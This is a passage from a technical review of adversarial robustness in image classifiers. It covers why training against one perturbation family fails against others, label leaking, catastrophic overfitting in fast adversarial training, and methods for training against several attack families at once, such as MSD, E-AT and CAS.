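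For the three-input classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5), the derivatives are the weights themselves, so the penalty is 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 5.25. An L2 change of length 0.1 can move the score by at most 0.1 × √5.25, or about 0.23, so shrinking the penalty limits what an L2 attacker can do. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.1 can move the score by up to 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.35. That sum can be up to √3 times as large as the square root of the penalty for three inputs, and up to √3,072, or about 55, times as large for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 picture. The method therefore does not protect equally against all attack families, even though it uses no attack during training. It also controls the network's behaviour only close to the training pictures.

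Zakariyya, Ayaz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quantitative Analysis of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks* that a tiny network can get this benefit from quantisation itself. They used QKeras, a library that rounds a network's numbers during training, to build a network of about a million weights, each taking one of three values. It occupies 410 KB, compared with about 4.5 MB at full precision. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.6%, or 80.6% with defensive distillation at a temperature of 50.

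The argument is that QKeras applies Jacobian regularisation layer by layer because it computes each layer's derivatives during training. But training practically any neural network involves computing these derivatives to update the weights, so if computing them were enough, ordinary networks would be robust too. Regularisation also requires adding the size of the derivatives to the loss so that training makes them smaller. The experiments compare whole networks with different designs, so they cannot show that a Jacobian effect caused any of the differences.

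The results are mixed. On CIFAR-10, the standard ResNet from the MLPerf Tiny benchmark generally did better than the three-valued network, on unaltered pictures and under attack. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers from street photographs, the three-valued network did better under FGSM, PGD and Square Attack but worse under the other three attacks. Zakariyya and colleagues report that the three-valued network beat Quanos, an earlier method that chooses the number of bits for each layer, on CIFAR-10 under FGSM and PGD at several budgets. It did slightly worse under Square Attack than a larger network that adds random noise as a defence.

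Some of the attacks were also weak. In the comparison with Quanos, PGD took seven steps of 2/255, so it could move a pixel value at most 14/255 from its starting point, while the largest budget was 32/255. In the main comparison, Square Attack ran for only ten iterations, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 in Costa and Pinto's tests. Some baselines also seem to have been trained badly. An 8-bit version of the network reached only 33.8% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, and a 4-bit version 50.2%, whereas other researchers lose a percentage point or less at 8 bits.

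The study is more convincing on memory than on robustness. Zakariyya and colleagues applied the same quantisation method to MobileNetV2, which reduced the network from about 8.8 MB to 102 KB and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.6% to 85.2%, but they did not test the smaller version against attacks.

### The attack families that nobody tried on trained models

Costa and Pinto ran an L0 attack (JSMA) and an L1 attack (EAD) only on undefended networks. Both still did considerable damage to the 8-bit networks, with JSMA leaving them at 28% to 49% accuracy and EAD at 27% to 69%. Costa and Pinto then dropped both attacks from the tests of defences, keeping mainly those that had harmed the quantised networks most, so the defended networks faced only L∞ and L2 attacks.

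The omission matters because, in tests by Scionis and colleagues, large CIFAR-10 networks trained against L∞ attacks averaged only about 10% accuracy under L1 attacks. Small networks trained the same way may be just as vulnerable, but the microcontroller results don't show whether they are.

The tests also omit the attacks a stranger could most easily carry out on a real device. Huckelberry and colleagues changed pixel values digitally, as did Costa and Pinto. None of their experiments covers stickers, fog, blur, rotation or changes in lighting.

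The wider IoT literature adds little evidence about image classifiers, since the industrial studies that Alsaidlani and colleagues reviewed mostly concern sensor readings or network traffic. A defence that works on such data may fail on images, because the changes an attacker is allowed to make are different. Counting all IoT studies that test adversarial training therefore greatly overstates the evidence for cameras.

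## Why does training on one attack family fail against another?

Adversarial training lowers the loss only on changes that the training attack is allowed to make, so it does not directly prepare a network for other changes. A feature that helps the network resist one attack family may also make it more vulnerable to another. If the training attack uses a weak search method, the network may learn to recognise the images that method produces, which leaves it vulnerable even to other attacks in the same family.

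### The loss covers only the permitted changes

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so it is a point in 3,072-dimensional space. L∞ training at 8/255 allows changes within a small cube around that point. Each face of the cube is only 0.031 from the centre, but a corner changes all 3,072 values by that amount, so its distance from the centre is 1.74 in L2 and 96 in L1.

The usual L2 budget of 0.5 gives a ball that extends past the faces of the L∞ cube but stays well short of its corners. The usual L1 budget of 12 gives a shape with long spikes, because an attacker can use the whole budget on twelve values and change each by about 32 times the L∞ limit.

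The harm this does depends on how many input values the network relies on. The table uses a linear score that gives some of the 3,072 values weights of equal size and ignores the rest, with the absolute weights adding up to 1. It shows how far each attacker can lower the score, assuming no value reaches the limit of its allowed range.

| Values the score depends on | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
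|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| 300 | 0.031 | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| 12 | 0.031 | 0.144 | 1.000 |

The L∞ attacker does the same harm in every row, so L∞ training does not favor any of these classifiers over the others, but the L1 attacker does 256 times as much harm in the last row as in the first. A network could reach a very low L∞ loss and still depend on a dozen values.

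Other attack families permit changes even further outside the L∞ limit. Shifting a picture by one pixel can move a value beside a sharp edge from 0.1 to 0.9, a change of 25 times that limit. A 10 × 10 pixel sticker replaces 300 values with whatever the attacker printed.

### A feature can be strong against one family and weak against another

Adding the missing changes to training may not be enough, because gaps in the loss are not the only cause of failure. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that for some data no classifier can resist both L∞ and L1 changes, however it was trained.

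Their data has two equally likely categories, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has d + 1 values:

x₀ = y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise

x₁, …, x_d ~ N(yη, 1), independently, with η = α/√d

Here N(yη, 1) is a bell curve with mean yη and standard deviation 1, and α is a positive constant. x₀ is a strong feature because it usually identifies the category by itself. Each of the other values is nearly useless alone, because its average differs by only 2η between the categories, but the sum of thousands of them is very informative. Loosely, x₀ is like one bold mark in a picture, and the other values are like a faint texture across it.

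Theorem 1 says that if the L∞ budget is 2η and the L1 budget is 2, every classifier f satisfies

½ · [ error of f under L∞ + error of f under L1 ] ≥ ½

To see how this works, take d = 10,000, η = 0.02 and p₀ = 0.95. The L∞ budget is then 0.04.

One classifier uses only the sign of the feature x₀ and is wrong on 5% of unaltered inputs. An L∞ attacker can only move x₀ from 1 to 0.96, which doesn't change its sign, so the error stays at 5%. An L1 attacker can use the whole budget on x₀ and move it from 1 to −1, which makes the classifier wrong on every input.

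Another classifier adds up the weak features and ignores x₀. For y = +1, the sum averages 10,000 × 0.02 = 200, with a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100. The classifier errs when the sum falls below zero, two standard deviations under the average, which happens 2.3% of the time. An L∞ attacker can lower every weak feature by 0.04, which moves the average to −200. An L1 attacker can lower the sum by only 2, which moves the average to 198.

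| Classifier | Error, no attack | Error, L∞ | Error, L1 | Average of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 5.0% | 5.0% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Sum of weak features | 2.3% | 97.7% | 2.4% | 50.1% |

Both of these do slightly worse than a classifier that always answers "+1", which has an average error of 50%.

No classifier can avoid this limit by combining the two kinds of feature differently. Suppose the L∞ attacker takes an input of category +1 and lowers every weak feature by 2η. The strong feature still looks like +1, but the weak features now look like −1. If the L1 attacker takes an input of category −1 and flips x₀, the strong feature again looks like +1 and the weak features like −1. The two altered inputs follow the same distribution but have different correct answers, so a classifier that is right about one is wrong about the other. The same argument works with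 the categories swapped. Accuracy under these two attacks therefore adds up to exactly 100%, regardless of the amount of data or the size of the network, and stronger attacks can only lower the total.

Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations. They note that Demontis and colleagues had earlier found a similar trade-off between L∞ and L1 robustness in linear classifiers.

They also found a feature of this kind in a real network, which was trained against L∞ changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which most pixels are pure black or pure white. Its first layer contained filters that compute max(0, c · (x − 0.3)) for some constant c, so they output zero for any pixel value up to 0.3. An L∞ attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, so the filters still output zero. The network kept 91.1% accuracy under L∞ attacks. But an L1 attacker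 with a budget of 10 can turn ten black pixels white, and accuracy under L1 attacks was 12.1%, about the same as the 12.4% of a network with no defence.

The same filters hid a weakness against L2 attacks. Their gradient is zero below the threshold, so PGD can't use it to find which black pixels to raise. Accuracy was 78.1% under L2 PGD but only 14.0% under Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients. Testing with PGD alone would have suggested that L∞ training carries over very well to L2.

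### Rotations, and attacks that mix families

Tramèr and Boneh extend the argument to small rotations and shifts. They arrange the features in a grid and let the attacker swap x₀ with any of N nearby positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49. (For this result x₀ also varies around +1 or −1, with standard deviation 1/α, and no longer takes exactly those values.)

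A classifier can resist the shifts by ignoring all N positions and using the weak features elsewhere, but then L∞ noise defeats it. A classifier that relies on x₀ resists the noise, but the attacker can use a shift to hide x₀ among the weak features. By Theorem 2, any classifier's average error over the two families is at least ½ − O(1/√N), which approaches ½ as N grows. With α = 2, N = 49 and at least 200 weak features, one classifier can keep its error below 10% against the shifts, and another can do the same against the noise. Any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% over the two families, according to a numerical estimate.

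An attacker can also combine attack families on the same picture. Tramèr and Boneh define an affine attack, which uses a fraction β of one family's budget and 1 − β of another's.

When the score is linear, an attacker gains nothing by mixing perturbations from two norms. If the full L∞ budget lowers the score by 0.8 and the full L1 budget lowers it by 0.6, then using half of each lowers it by 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, which is less than the 0.8 from L∞ alone.

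Rotations and shifts are different because their harm does not shrink in proportion to the budget. Moving a strong feature by one pixel can do as much damage as moving it by three. Suppose the score is 1.1, and the full L∞ budget and the most harmful shift each lower it by 1, so neither attack alone changes the predicted label. If that shift only swaps x₀ with its neighbour, it uses 2/49 of the shift budget and leaves 47/49 of the noise budget. Together they lower the score by 1.96, to −0.86, which changes the predicted label. Theorem 4 proves that mixing L∞ noise with shifts is strictly stronger than choosing the better of the two for each picture, for linear classifiers on this data that give x₀ the largest weight and all features positive weights.

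The effect also appears in neural networks. The table gives accuracy for networks trained on both families in each pair, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels.

| Dataset and families | Attacker picks one family per picture | Attacker mixes them |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and L1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

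Mixing two norms barely helped the attacker, as one would expect if the networks behave almost linearly near each picture. Mixing can help more against a nonlinear classifier. In the same toy data, with slightly different budgets (1.5η under L∞ and 3 under L1), one such classifier keeps its error to 35% or less against an attacker who must choose one norm. But an attacker who uses two thirds of the L∞ budget and one third of the L1 budget can move both x₀ and the average of every weak feature to 0. The input then no longer depends on the category, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

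High union accuracy does not show that a network can resist combined attacks, because it may withstand every attack on a list and still fail when someone combines two of them. Combining rotation with another attack may be easy against a camera, since a doorbell that hangs slightly crooked already supplies some of the rotation.

### Label leaking

Training can also fail against the attack family it was meant to cover, if the network adapts to the way the attack searches. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found this in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* when they trained a network on ImageNet with FGSM. The attack made pictures easier for the network to classify: it got 76.6% of unaltered pictures right, but 88.7% of those that FGSM had altered by up to 8 brightness levels.

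"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" proposes that an FGSM perturbation contains a clue to the correct category because FGSM uses that category to compute it. The paper calls this label leaking. The clue can be strong. With a linear score and two categories, FGSM adds a fixed pattern of small pluses and minuses for one category and the reverse pattern for the other. A network can detect the pattern by multiplying each value in the picture by the pattern's sign at that position and adding up the results. On a CIFAR-10 picture with a budget of 8/255, the pattern contributes 96 to this sum, positive for one category and negative for the other. If the signs look random, the picture itself contributes only about 30 in either direction, so the sum easily reveals the category even though each pixel changes too little to notice.

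Kurakin and colleagues then trained a network with a one-step attack that doesn't require the correct label, because it moves the picture toward the category the network gives the lowest probability. Accuracy was 77.3% on unaltered pictures and 73.4% under the attack, so labels were no longer leaking. They also re-examined an earlier MNIST network and found that it had leaked only 79 labels in 10,000, too few for anyone to have noticed.

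Removing the leak did not make the network robust. The table compares a network trained with this one-step attack with an ordinary network, at 8 brightness levels, under two attacks that each take many steps.

| Test attack (L∞) | One-step training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated steps toward the least likely category | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| BIM | 23.5% | 26.4% |

Every attack here belongs to the L∞ family. The network had learned to resist single-step attacks, but an attack that searched the same set of allowed perturbations more effectively still fooled it.

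### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named a sudden form of this failure catastrophic overfitting. During one-step training, accuracy under PGD rises and then drops to almost zero, often within one pass through the data. Their CIFAR-10 network trained with plain FGSM at 8/255 ended with 85.2% clean accuracy and 0.00% under PGD. Starting each step from a random point raised PGD accuracy to 44.0%, and lengthening the step to 10/255 raised it further to 46.1%. Lengthening the step to 16/255 returned it to 0.00%.

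They suggested that plain FGSM fails because it moves nearly every value by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network trains only on the corners of the cube and overfits to them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by running PGD training with every perturbation pushed out to a corner. The network reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training. Training only on corners is evidently enough, provided the attack finds a harmful one.

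FGSM is sure to find the most harmful corner only if the gradient is the same throughout the cube. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how nearly this holds with

gradient alignment = average of cos( ∇ₓL(w, x, y), ∇ₓL(w, x + r, y) )

where r is a random change within the budget and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. In their run with FGSM training, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the data. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. From then on, FGSM was choosing almost harmless corners, and training on them taught the network nothing about the harmful ones.

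This also explains the benefit of a random start better than added variety does. A random start shortens the perturbation on average, and the gradient changes less over a shorter distance. With early stopping in both cases, a plain FGSM step of 7/255 gave 45.4% robust accuracy, about the same as the 45.6% with a random start. The random start also only postpones the problem, since training with it still ended at 0% robust accuracy at a budget of 10/255.

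Small networks can collapse this way too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the same collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise, and setting it to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Engineers who choose one-step training for a tiny IoT model to save computation therefore cannot rely on its size to prevent the collapse.

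In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) link the collapse to label leaking. They gave each picture a random label and computed the FGSM perturbation for that label. A network that had collapsed at a budget of 16/255 then predicted the random label over 90% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. At 8/255 the figure reached about 40%. The network was largely classifying the perturbation rather than the picture. In another collapsed network, removing one of the 64 first-layer channels cut accuracy under FGSM from 99.3% to 13.0% but changed clean accuracy by only 0.4 points.

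*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes how a collapsed network trained with FGSM may withstand a perturbation of the full permitted size but misclassify the same picture when the perturbation is smaller.

The collapse is easy to miss during training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a network's weights every 100 batches and compared them with a running average of the weights. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights gradually from the running average to the collapsed network. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robust accuracy fell by about 70% or more. The loss therefore does almost nothing to push training back toward the robust weights. Testing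 with a weak attack can also hide the collapse, since accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network.

The running average of the weights stayed robust, at 44% to 46%. Pan therefore resets the weights to this average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops. The reset works when added to a one-step method with extra loss terms, but not with plain FGSM training. With the one-step method, it reached 50.5% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and none of the four runs collapsed.

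Other recent methods also do well. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty training methods under the same conditions. The best one-step methods reached about 50% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, close to the 50.5% of PGD training with averaged weights, in less than half the time. Plain FGSM training reached 37.3%, and only because the benchmark keeps the best checkpoint from each run. Some methods remain unreliable. ELLE, for example, averaged 32.5% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points.

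All these repairs concern protection within the L∞ family, not the gap between families.

### How well do these causes fit the measurements?

Theorem 1 concerns artificial data, and Tramèr and Boneh caution that such distributions are much simpler than real images. They offer a plausible hypothesis that networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial patterns that share some properties with the features in the artificial data.

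The conflict also depends on the attack budgets. If the L∞ budget in the worked example drops from 0.04 to 0.01, a simple classifier that sums the weak features has an error of 15.9% under L∞ and still only 2.4% under L1, so it resists both attacks fairly well. The theorem proves that two attack families can be incompatible, but experiments are needed to determine whether they are incompatible for photographs at the usual budgets.

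The experiments so far suggest a partial conflict at most. On CIFAR-10, the network that Tramèr and Boneh trained against L1 changes of about 7.8 kept 66.2% accuracy under L1 attacks and 53.4% under L∞ changes of 4/255. Its average of about 60% exceeds the 50% that a complete conflict, as in Theorem 1, would allow. The L2-trained ResNet-18 that Scionis and colleagues tested scored about 44% under both L∞ and L1 attacks. But Kang and colleagues found that training against strong warping lowered accuracy under every other attack. That looks more like a real conflict, though the network may have lacked the capacity to learn anything else. The two explanations are hard to separate, especially in networks small enough for a microcontroller.

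Some protection does carry over between attack families, possibly because their sets of permitted changes overlap. Every change with an L2 or L1 size of up to 0.031 lies inside the L∞ cube for 8/255, so a network that is correct throughout the cube must withstand it. But 0.031 is only a sixteenth of the usual L2 budget and less than 1/380 of the usual L1 budget.

Beyond that guaranteed core, the sets partly overlap, but the amount of overlap is a poor predictor of how well L∞ training protects against other attacks. Scionis and colleagues measured average accuracies of about 65% under L2 attacks and 10% under L1 attacks after L∞ training, even though more of the L1 set lies inside the L∞ cube. Ignoring the limits at 0 and 1, a random change from the L1 set falls inside the cube about 37% of the time, compared with about 21% for the L2 set.

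However, attackers choose changes that do the most harm, rather than random ones. When the score is nearly linear, the most harmful L2 change follows the gradient. If the gradient is spread over many values, most of that change stays in or near the cube. The most harmful L1 change alters a few values and ends up far outside the cube.

A smoother decision function probably explains more of the carry-over. L∞ training reduces the total slope of the network's scores around each picture, and a smaller slope limits every attacker to some extent. For linear scores like those in the first table, an L2 attacker can do no more harm than the L∞ attacker if the score depends equally on about 250 values or more. For an L1 attacker the threshold is about 380 values, and the harm grows much faster than under L2 as the number of values falls. This fits the good carry-over to L2 and the poor carry-over to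 L1. The linear calculation is only an approximation, because networks are nearly linear only over short distances and an L1 attacker may push a value across its entire range.

An experiment by Garaev and colleagues suggests that this smoothness matters at least as much as the choice of features. They tested the hypothesis of Ilyas and colleagues (2019) that attacks exploit fragile but useful features, and that a network trained on pictures with only robust features should resist attacks. To make such pictures, they started from random noise and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network represented it the same way as a real picture. Then they trained an ordinary network on these pictures.

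With an L∞-trained ResNet-50 as the source, the new network kept only 15.5% accuracy under L∞ changes of 0.025, compared with 68.3% for the source. With an L2-trained source, the new network kept 20.2% under L2 changes of 0.5, compared with 75% for the source. Making the pictures may have removed some robust features, and ordinary training may have found fragile patterns in them anyway. But the new networks never trained on altered versions of these pictures, so nothing in their training kept their scores steady when a picture changed slightly.

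## Can one model be trained against several attack families at once?

One model can be trained against several attack families at once. It resists them as a group far better than a model trained against only one, but it usually resists each family slightly less well than a model trained against that family alone. The available methods differ greatly in training time but little in accuracy.

### Training on every attack or only on the worst

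To cover three norms, an engineer replaces S, the set of permitted perturbations in the min–max objective, with the union of the L∞, L2 and L1 sets. Ordinary PGD is not built to search such a union, because its steps and its projection both belong to a single norm. Tramèr and Boneh therefore run a separate attack for each family on every training picture, which gives perturbations δ₁, …, δₙ, and they combine the results in one of two ways:

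"max": min over w of E [ max over i of L(w, x + δᵢ, y) ]

"avg": min over w of E [ (1/n) · Σᵢ L(w, x + δᵢ, y) ]

The three-input classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) gives its picture a score of 0.3. If the budgets are 0.1 under L∞, 0.15 under L2 and 0.2 under L1, the three attacks lower the score to −0.05, −0.04 and −0.10, with losses of 0.718, 0.715 and 0.744. The "max" method trains only on the L1 picture, which has the highest loss. The "avg" method trains on all three, with an average loss of 0.726. Only "max" directly targets union accuracy, but it discards two attacks that have nearly the same loss as the one it keeps and took just as long to compute. With three families, either method takes nearly three times as long as ordinary adversarial training.

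Training against L1 also needs a suitable attack. The L1 version of PGD changes only one value per step, so 20 steps change at most 20 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values. Tramèr and Boneh's replacement, SLIDE, changes a percentage of the values at each step, choosing those with the largest gradients. When they kept this percentage constant during training, the network overfitted to it, so they picked it at random between 0.5% and 20% for each attack.

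Networks trained against two or more attack families usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than specialists trained against one. On CIFAR-10, one specialist kept 71.0% accuracy under L∞ changes of 4/255, and another kept 66.2% under L1 changes of about 7.8. A single network that matched both could have had a union accuracy (the share of images classified correctly under both attacks) of up to 66.2%. The "max" network reached 61.1% and the "avg" network 59.4%. Training against L1 alone gave 53.1%, compared with 16.4% for L∞ alone, so including the harder family accounted for much of the benefit.

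The "max" network's accuracy was 65.7% under L∞ and 62.5% under L1, both close to its union accuracy, so the two attacks mostly fooled it on the same pictures. Both jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on their training pictures. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised these pictures because they could not learn features that resist both attacks. A network with a few hundred thousand weights has much less room to memorise them.

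The method failed badly on MNIST. Specialist networks kept 91.1% accuracy under L∞, 78.5% under L1 and 71.8% under L2. The "max" network, trained against all three, kept at least 70% under every gradient attack, but the gradient-free Boundary Attack cut its L2 accuracy to 59.7%, and its union accuracy over all the attacks was only 52%. It had learned the same threshold filters as the L∞-trained MNIST network, and these hid the gradients that the L1 and L2 attacks needed. Training with a strong gradient attack had thus rewarded gradient masking. Quantised networks also mask gradients, so engineers should be especially wary of multi-family results on them that rely only on gradient attacks.

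### Multi steepest descent

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argue that separate attacks are short-sighted, because each one searches its own set and ignores the others. They also found that "max" and "avg" could produce lopsided networks, strong under one norm and weak under another, in ways that varied between datasets. Their multi steepest descent (MSD) builds a single perturbation δ and reconsiders the norm at every step:

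1. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
2. Try one step for each norm. The L∞ step moves every value by the same amount, the L2 step follows the gradient, and the L1 step changes only the values with the largest gradients.
3. Project each result back into the budget for its norm.
4. Keep whichever result has the highest loss, and repeat.

The search can therefore begin with small changes across the whole image and end with large changes to a few pixels. Each step takes three forward passes and one backward pass, compared with one of each for PGD, so training takes about twice as long as for a single family.

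Maini and colleagues report a union accuracy of 47.0% over the three norms at the conventional CIFAR-10 budgets, compared with 40.6% for the best simpler method. On MNIST, they report 58.4%, compared with 42.1%.

### One attack per batch

Stochastic adversarial training (SAT), which Divyam Madaan, Jinwoo Shin and Sung Ju Hwang introduced in 2021, picks one norm at random for each batch and runs only the attack for that norm. It takes no longer than ordinary adversarial training, no matter how many attack families it includes.

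Extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT) leaves out L2 attacks. Croce and Hein (2021), who propose it in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, start with linear classifiers. If two perturbations each leave a linear classifier's answer unchanged, so does any weighted average of them, because the score changes by the same weighted average of the two individual changes. A linear classifier that withstands the L1 and L∞ sets must therefore withstand every weighted average of perturbations from the two sets.

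These mixtures cover a good deal of new ground. With budgets of ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the L1 and L∞ sets by themselves contain every L2 change up to a length of only about 0.22. Once the mixtures are included, the guaranteed length is

r = ε₁ / √(ε₁/ε∞ − a + a²)

where a is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. Here ε₁/ε∞ = 382.5 and a = 0.5, so r = 12/√382.25, or about 0.61. This is more than the usual L2 budget of 0.5, so training on L2 should be unnecessary. The result is exact only for linear classifiers, and Croce and Hein conjecture that it holds approximately for networks. During training, E-AT alternates between L1 and L∞ and more often picks the norm under which the network is currently weaker.

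Croce and Hein also saved time by starting from a network that already resists attacks in one norm. They took a ResNet-18 trained against L∞ changes and fine-tuned it with each method for only three passes through the data. The table gives average results over five runs, at the conventional budgets.

| Fine-tuning | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | – |
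| SAT | 83.5% | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 |
| avg | 84.2% | 43.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 40.6% | 479 |
| max | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 |
| MSD | 82.2% | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

Eight minutes of fine-tuning with E-AT raised union accuracy from 7.7% to 42.2%, but lowered accuracy by about four points under L∞ attacks and one point on clean images. E-AT did as well under L2 changes as methods that trained on them, even though it never did, which supports the geometric argument.

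E-AT's union accuracy varied by about 0.8 points from run to run, so "max", MSD and E-AT are practically tied, and purely random choice is only about a point behind. MSD's lead over the simpler methods is much smaller here than in the tests by Maini and colleagues, perhaps because all the networks started from the same robust one. With gaps this small, engineers have little reason to run three attacks on each picture.

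Larger networks do better. With the same three passes, a WideResNet-70-16, one of the largest robust networks available at the time, reached a union accuracy above 51%. These tests used only AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, which Croce and Hein had earlier found accurate enough for adversarially trained networks.

### RAMP, S²O and larger L2 budgets

RAMP, a 2024 method, adds a loss term that pushes the network's raw scores to agree across attacks under different norms. It can be combined with Jin and colleagues' method, S²O, which penalises correlations between the network's weights. S²O estimates these correlations from the activations that enter the last layer, and it lengthens training by about 20%. Jin and colleagues compared union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets, both with an L1 budget of 12.

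| Method | L∞ 2/255, L2 0.5 | L∞ 8/255, L2 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| E-AT | 55.4% | 25.5% |
| Tramèr and Boneh | 56.4% | 35.6% |
| RAMP | 59.1% | 37.1% |
| RAMP with S²O | 59.9% | 37.5% |

S²O added 0.8 and 0.4 points, no more than results varied between repeated runs in Croce and Hein's experiments. RAMP's lead over the older methods is larger.

The first column is an easier test than it looks because its union covers two families in practice. An L∞ change of 2/255 on a CIFAR-10 picture has an L2 length of at most 0.43, so the L2 budget of 0.5 already permits every such change.

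In the second column, E-AT falls ten points behind Tramèr and Boneh's method, entirely because of L2 attacks. This fits the geometric argument, which guarantees protection only up to a length of about 0.61, while the L2 budget here is 1.5. Training can safely leave out a norm only if that norm's budget is small enough for training on the other two to cover it.

### Training against 21 attacks

The methods above mostly cover norm-based attacks, but a camera may also face fog, blur or colour shifts. Wang, Wei and colleagues trained networks against 21 attacks at once in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2026). Three of the attacks use the L∞, L2 and L1 norms. The other 18, which they group as semantic, include fog, snow, blur, JPEG artefacts, wood grain, whirlpools and colour shifts. Their method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), first appeared in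 November 2025.

They first measured how the attacks interfere with each other. Starting from an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, they fine-tuned on one attack for three passes, recorded the change in accuracy under every attack, and then moved on to the next attack. The resulting trade-off matrix has a row for each attack used in training and a column for each attack used in testing.

The matrix is highly asymmetric. Fine-tuning on L∞ raised accuracy under L2 by 7.7 points, but fine-tuning on L2 lowered accuracy under L∞ by 10.5 points. Training against a norm helped against most semantic attacks, whereas training against most semantic attacks reduced protection against the norms. Gabor noise was among the most useful attacks to train on, and training on JPEG artefacts did the most harm. The changes in the matrix add up to −35.5 points, so training on one attack after another lowered accuracy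 overall.

The order of training may explain some of this asymmetry. Each round of fine-tuning started from the network the previous round produced, and the L2 round came right after an L∞ round that had raised L∞ accuracy by 5.8 points. Part of the later drop in L∞ accuracy may be the loss of that gain.

Wang and colleagues blame the overall decline on parameter drift, meaning that a long stretch of training on one attack carries the weights out of the region where the network resists the others. For two attacks, they derive an approximate bound on the change in R, the average of the two adversarial losses, when the network trains on the second attack:

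change in R ≲ −‖g‖ · ‖Δw‖ · cos ψ + ½ · λ · ‖Δw‖²

Here g is the gradient of R, Δw is the change in the weights, ψ is the angle between g and the gradient of the second attack's loss, and λ is the largest curvature of R. The first term is the benefit of moving in a partly useful direction. The second is the harm from moving too far, and it grows with the square of the distance. The average loss should not rise as long as

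‖Δw‖ < 2 · ‖g‖ · cos ψ / λ

If ‖g‖ = 0.5, λ = 10 and the angle is 60°, the weights can safely move a distance of 0.05. The safe distance falls to about 0.017 at 80°, and the bound gives no guarantee at 90° or more. The derivation assumes a single small step straight down the second attack's gradient, but three passes through CIFAR-10 take more than a thousand steps at a typical batch size. The derivation therefore supports frequent switching between attacks but does not give engineers a reliable threshold.

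### How CAS chooses the next attack

CAS runs one attack per batch, like SAT, but treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. In the classic version, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide the coins between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that have hardly been tried. In CAS each attack is a machine, and the payout is the improvement in robustness. Before each batch, the method does the following:

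1. It fits a line to the logarithm of each attack's loss over that attack's recent uses. A falling line earns the attack a reward.
2. It checks how far every other attack's loss fell or rose between its last two uses, and divides the credit or blame among the attacks used in between, in proportion to how often each appeared.
3. It adds the two rewards to get R_v for attack v and computes the score exp(α · R_v) + √(2 · ln N / N_v), where N_v is the number of times CAS has used the attack, N is the total for all attacks, and α is usually 10.
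4. It draws the next attack at random, with probabilities proportional to these scores multiplied by weights that the engineer sets.

Suppose the loss under fog falls from 1.2 to 1.0 between two uses of fog, and 5 of the 20 batches in between used snow. If fog has a weight of 1, snow's reward is 5/20 × ln(1.2/1.0), or about 0.046. With no other rewards, the first part of snow's score is e^0.46, or about 1.6. The second part is higher for attacks that have been used less. After 1,000 batches, it is about 0.5 for an attack used 50 times and about 1.2 for one used 10 times.

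The credit rule is crude because snow gets its share of the credit even if training on it made the model less robust to fog and training on the other attacks more than made up for the loss. Frequent switching should average out some of these errors. CAS takes little compute because the rule needs no extra attacks.

### What CAS gained

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 for ten passes with CAS and with several alternatives. One of them, PCGrad, computes a gradient for each attack and removes the conflicting parts before updating the weights. The table shows CIFAR-10 results averaged over five runs, and times averaged over three datasets. The weighted average gives the three norms combined the same weight as the 18 semantic attacks combined.

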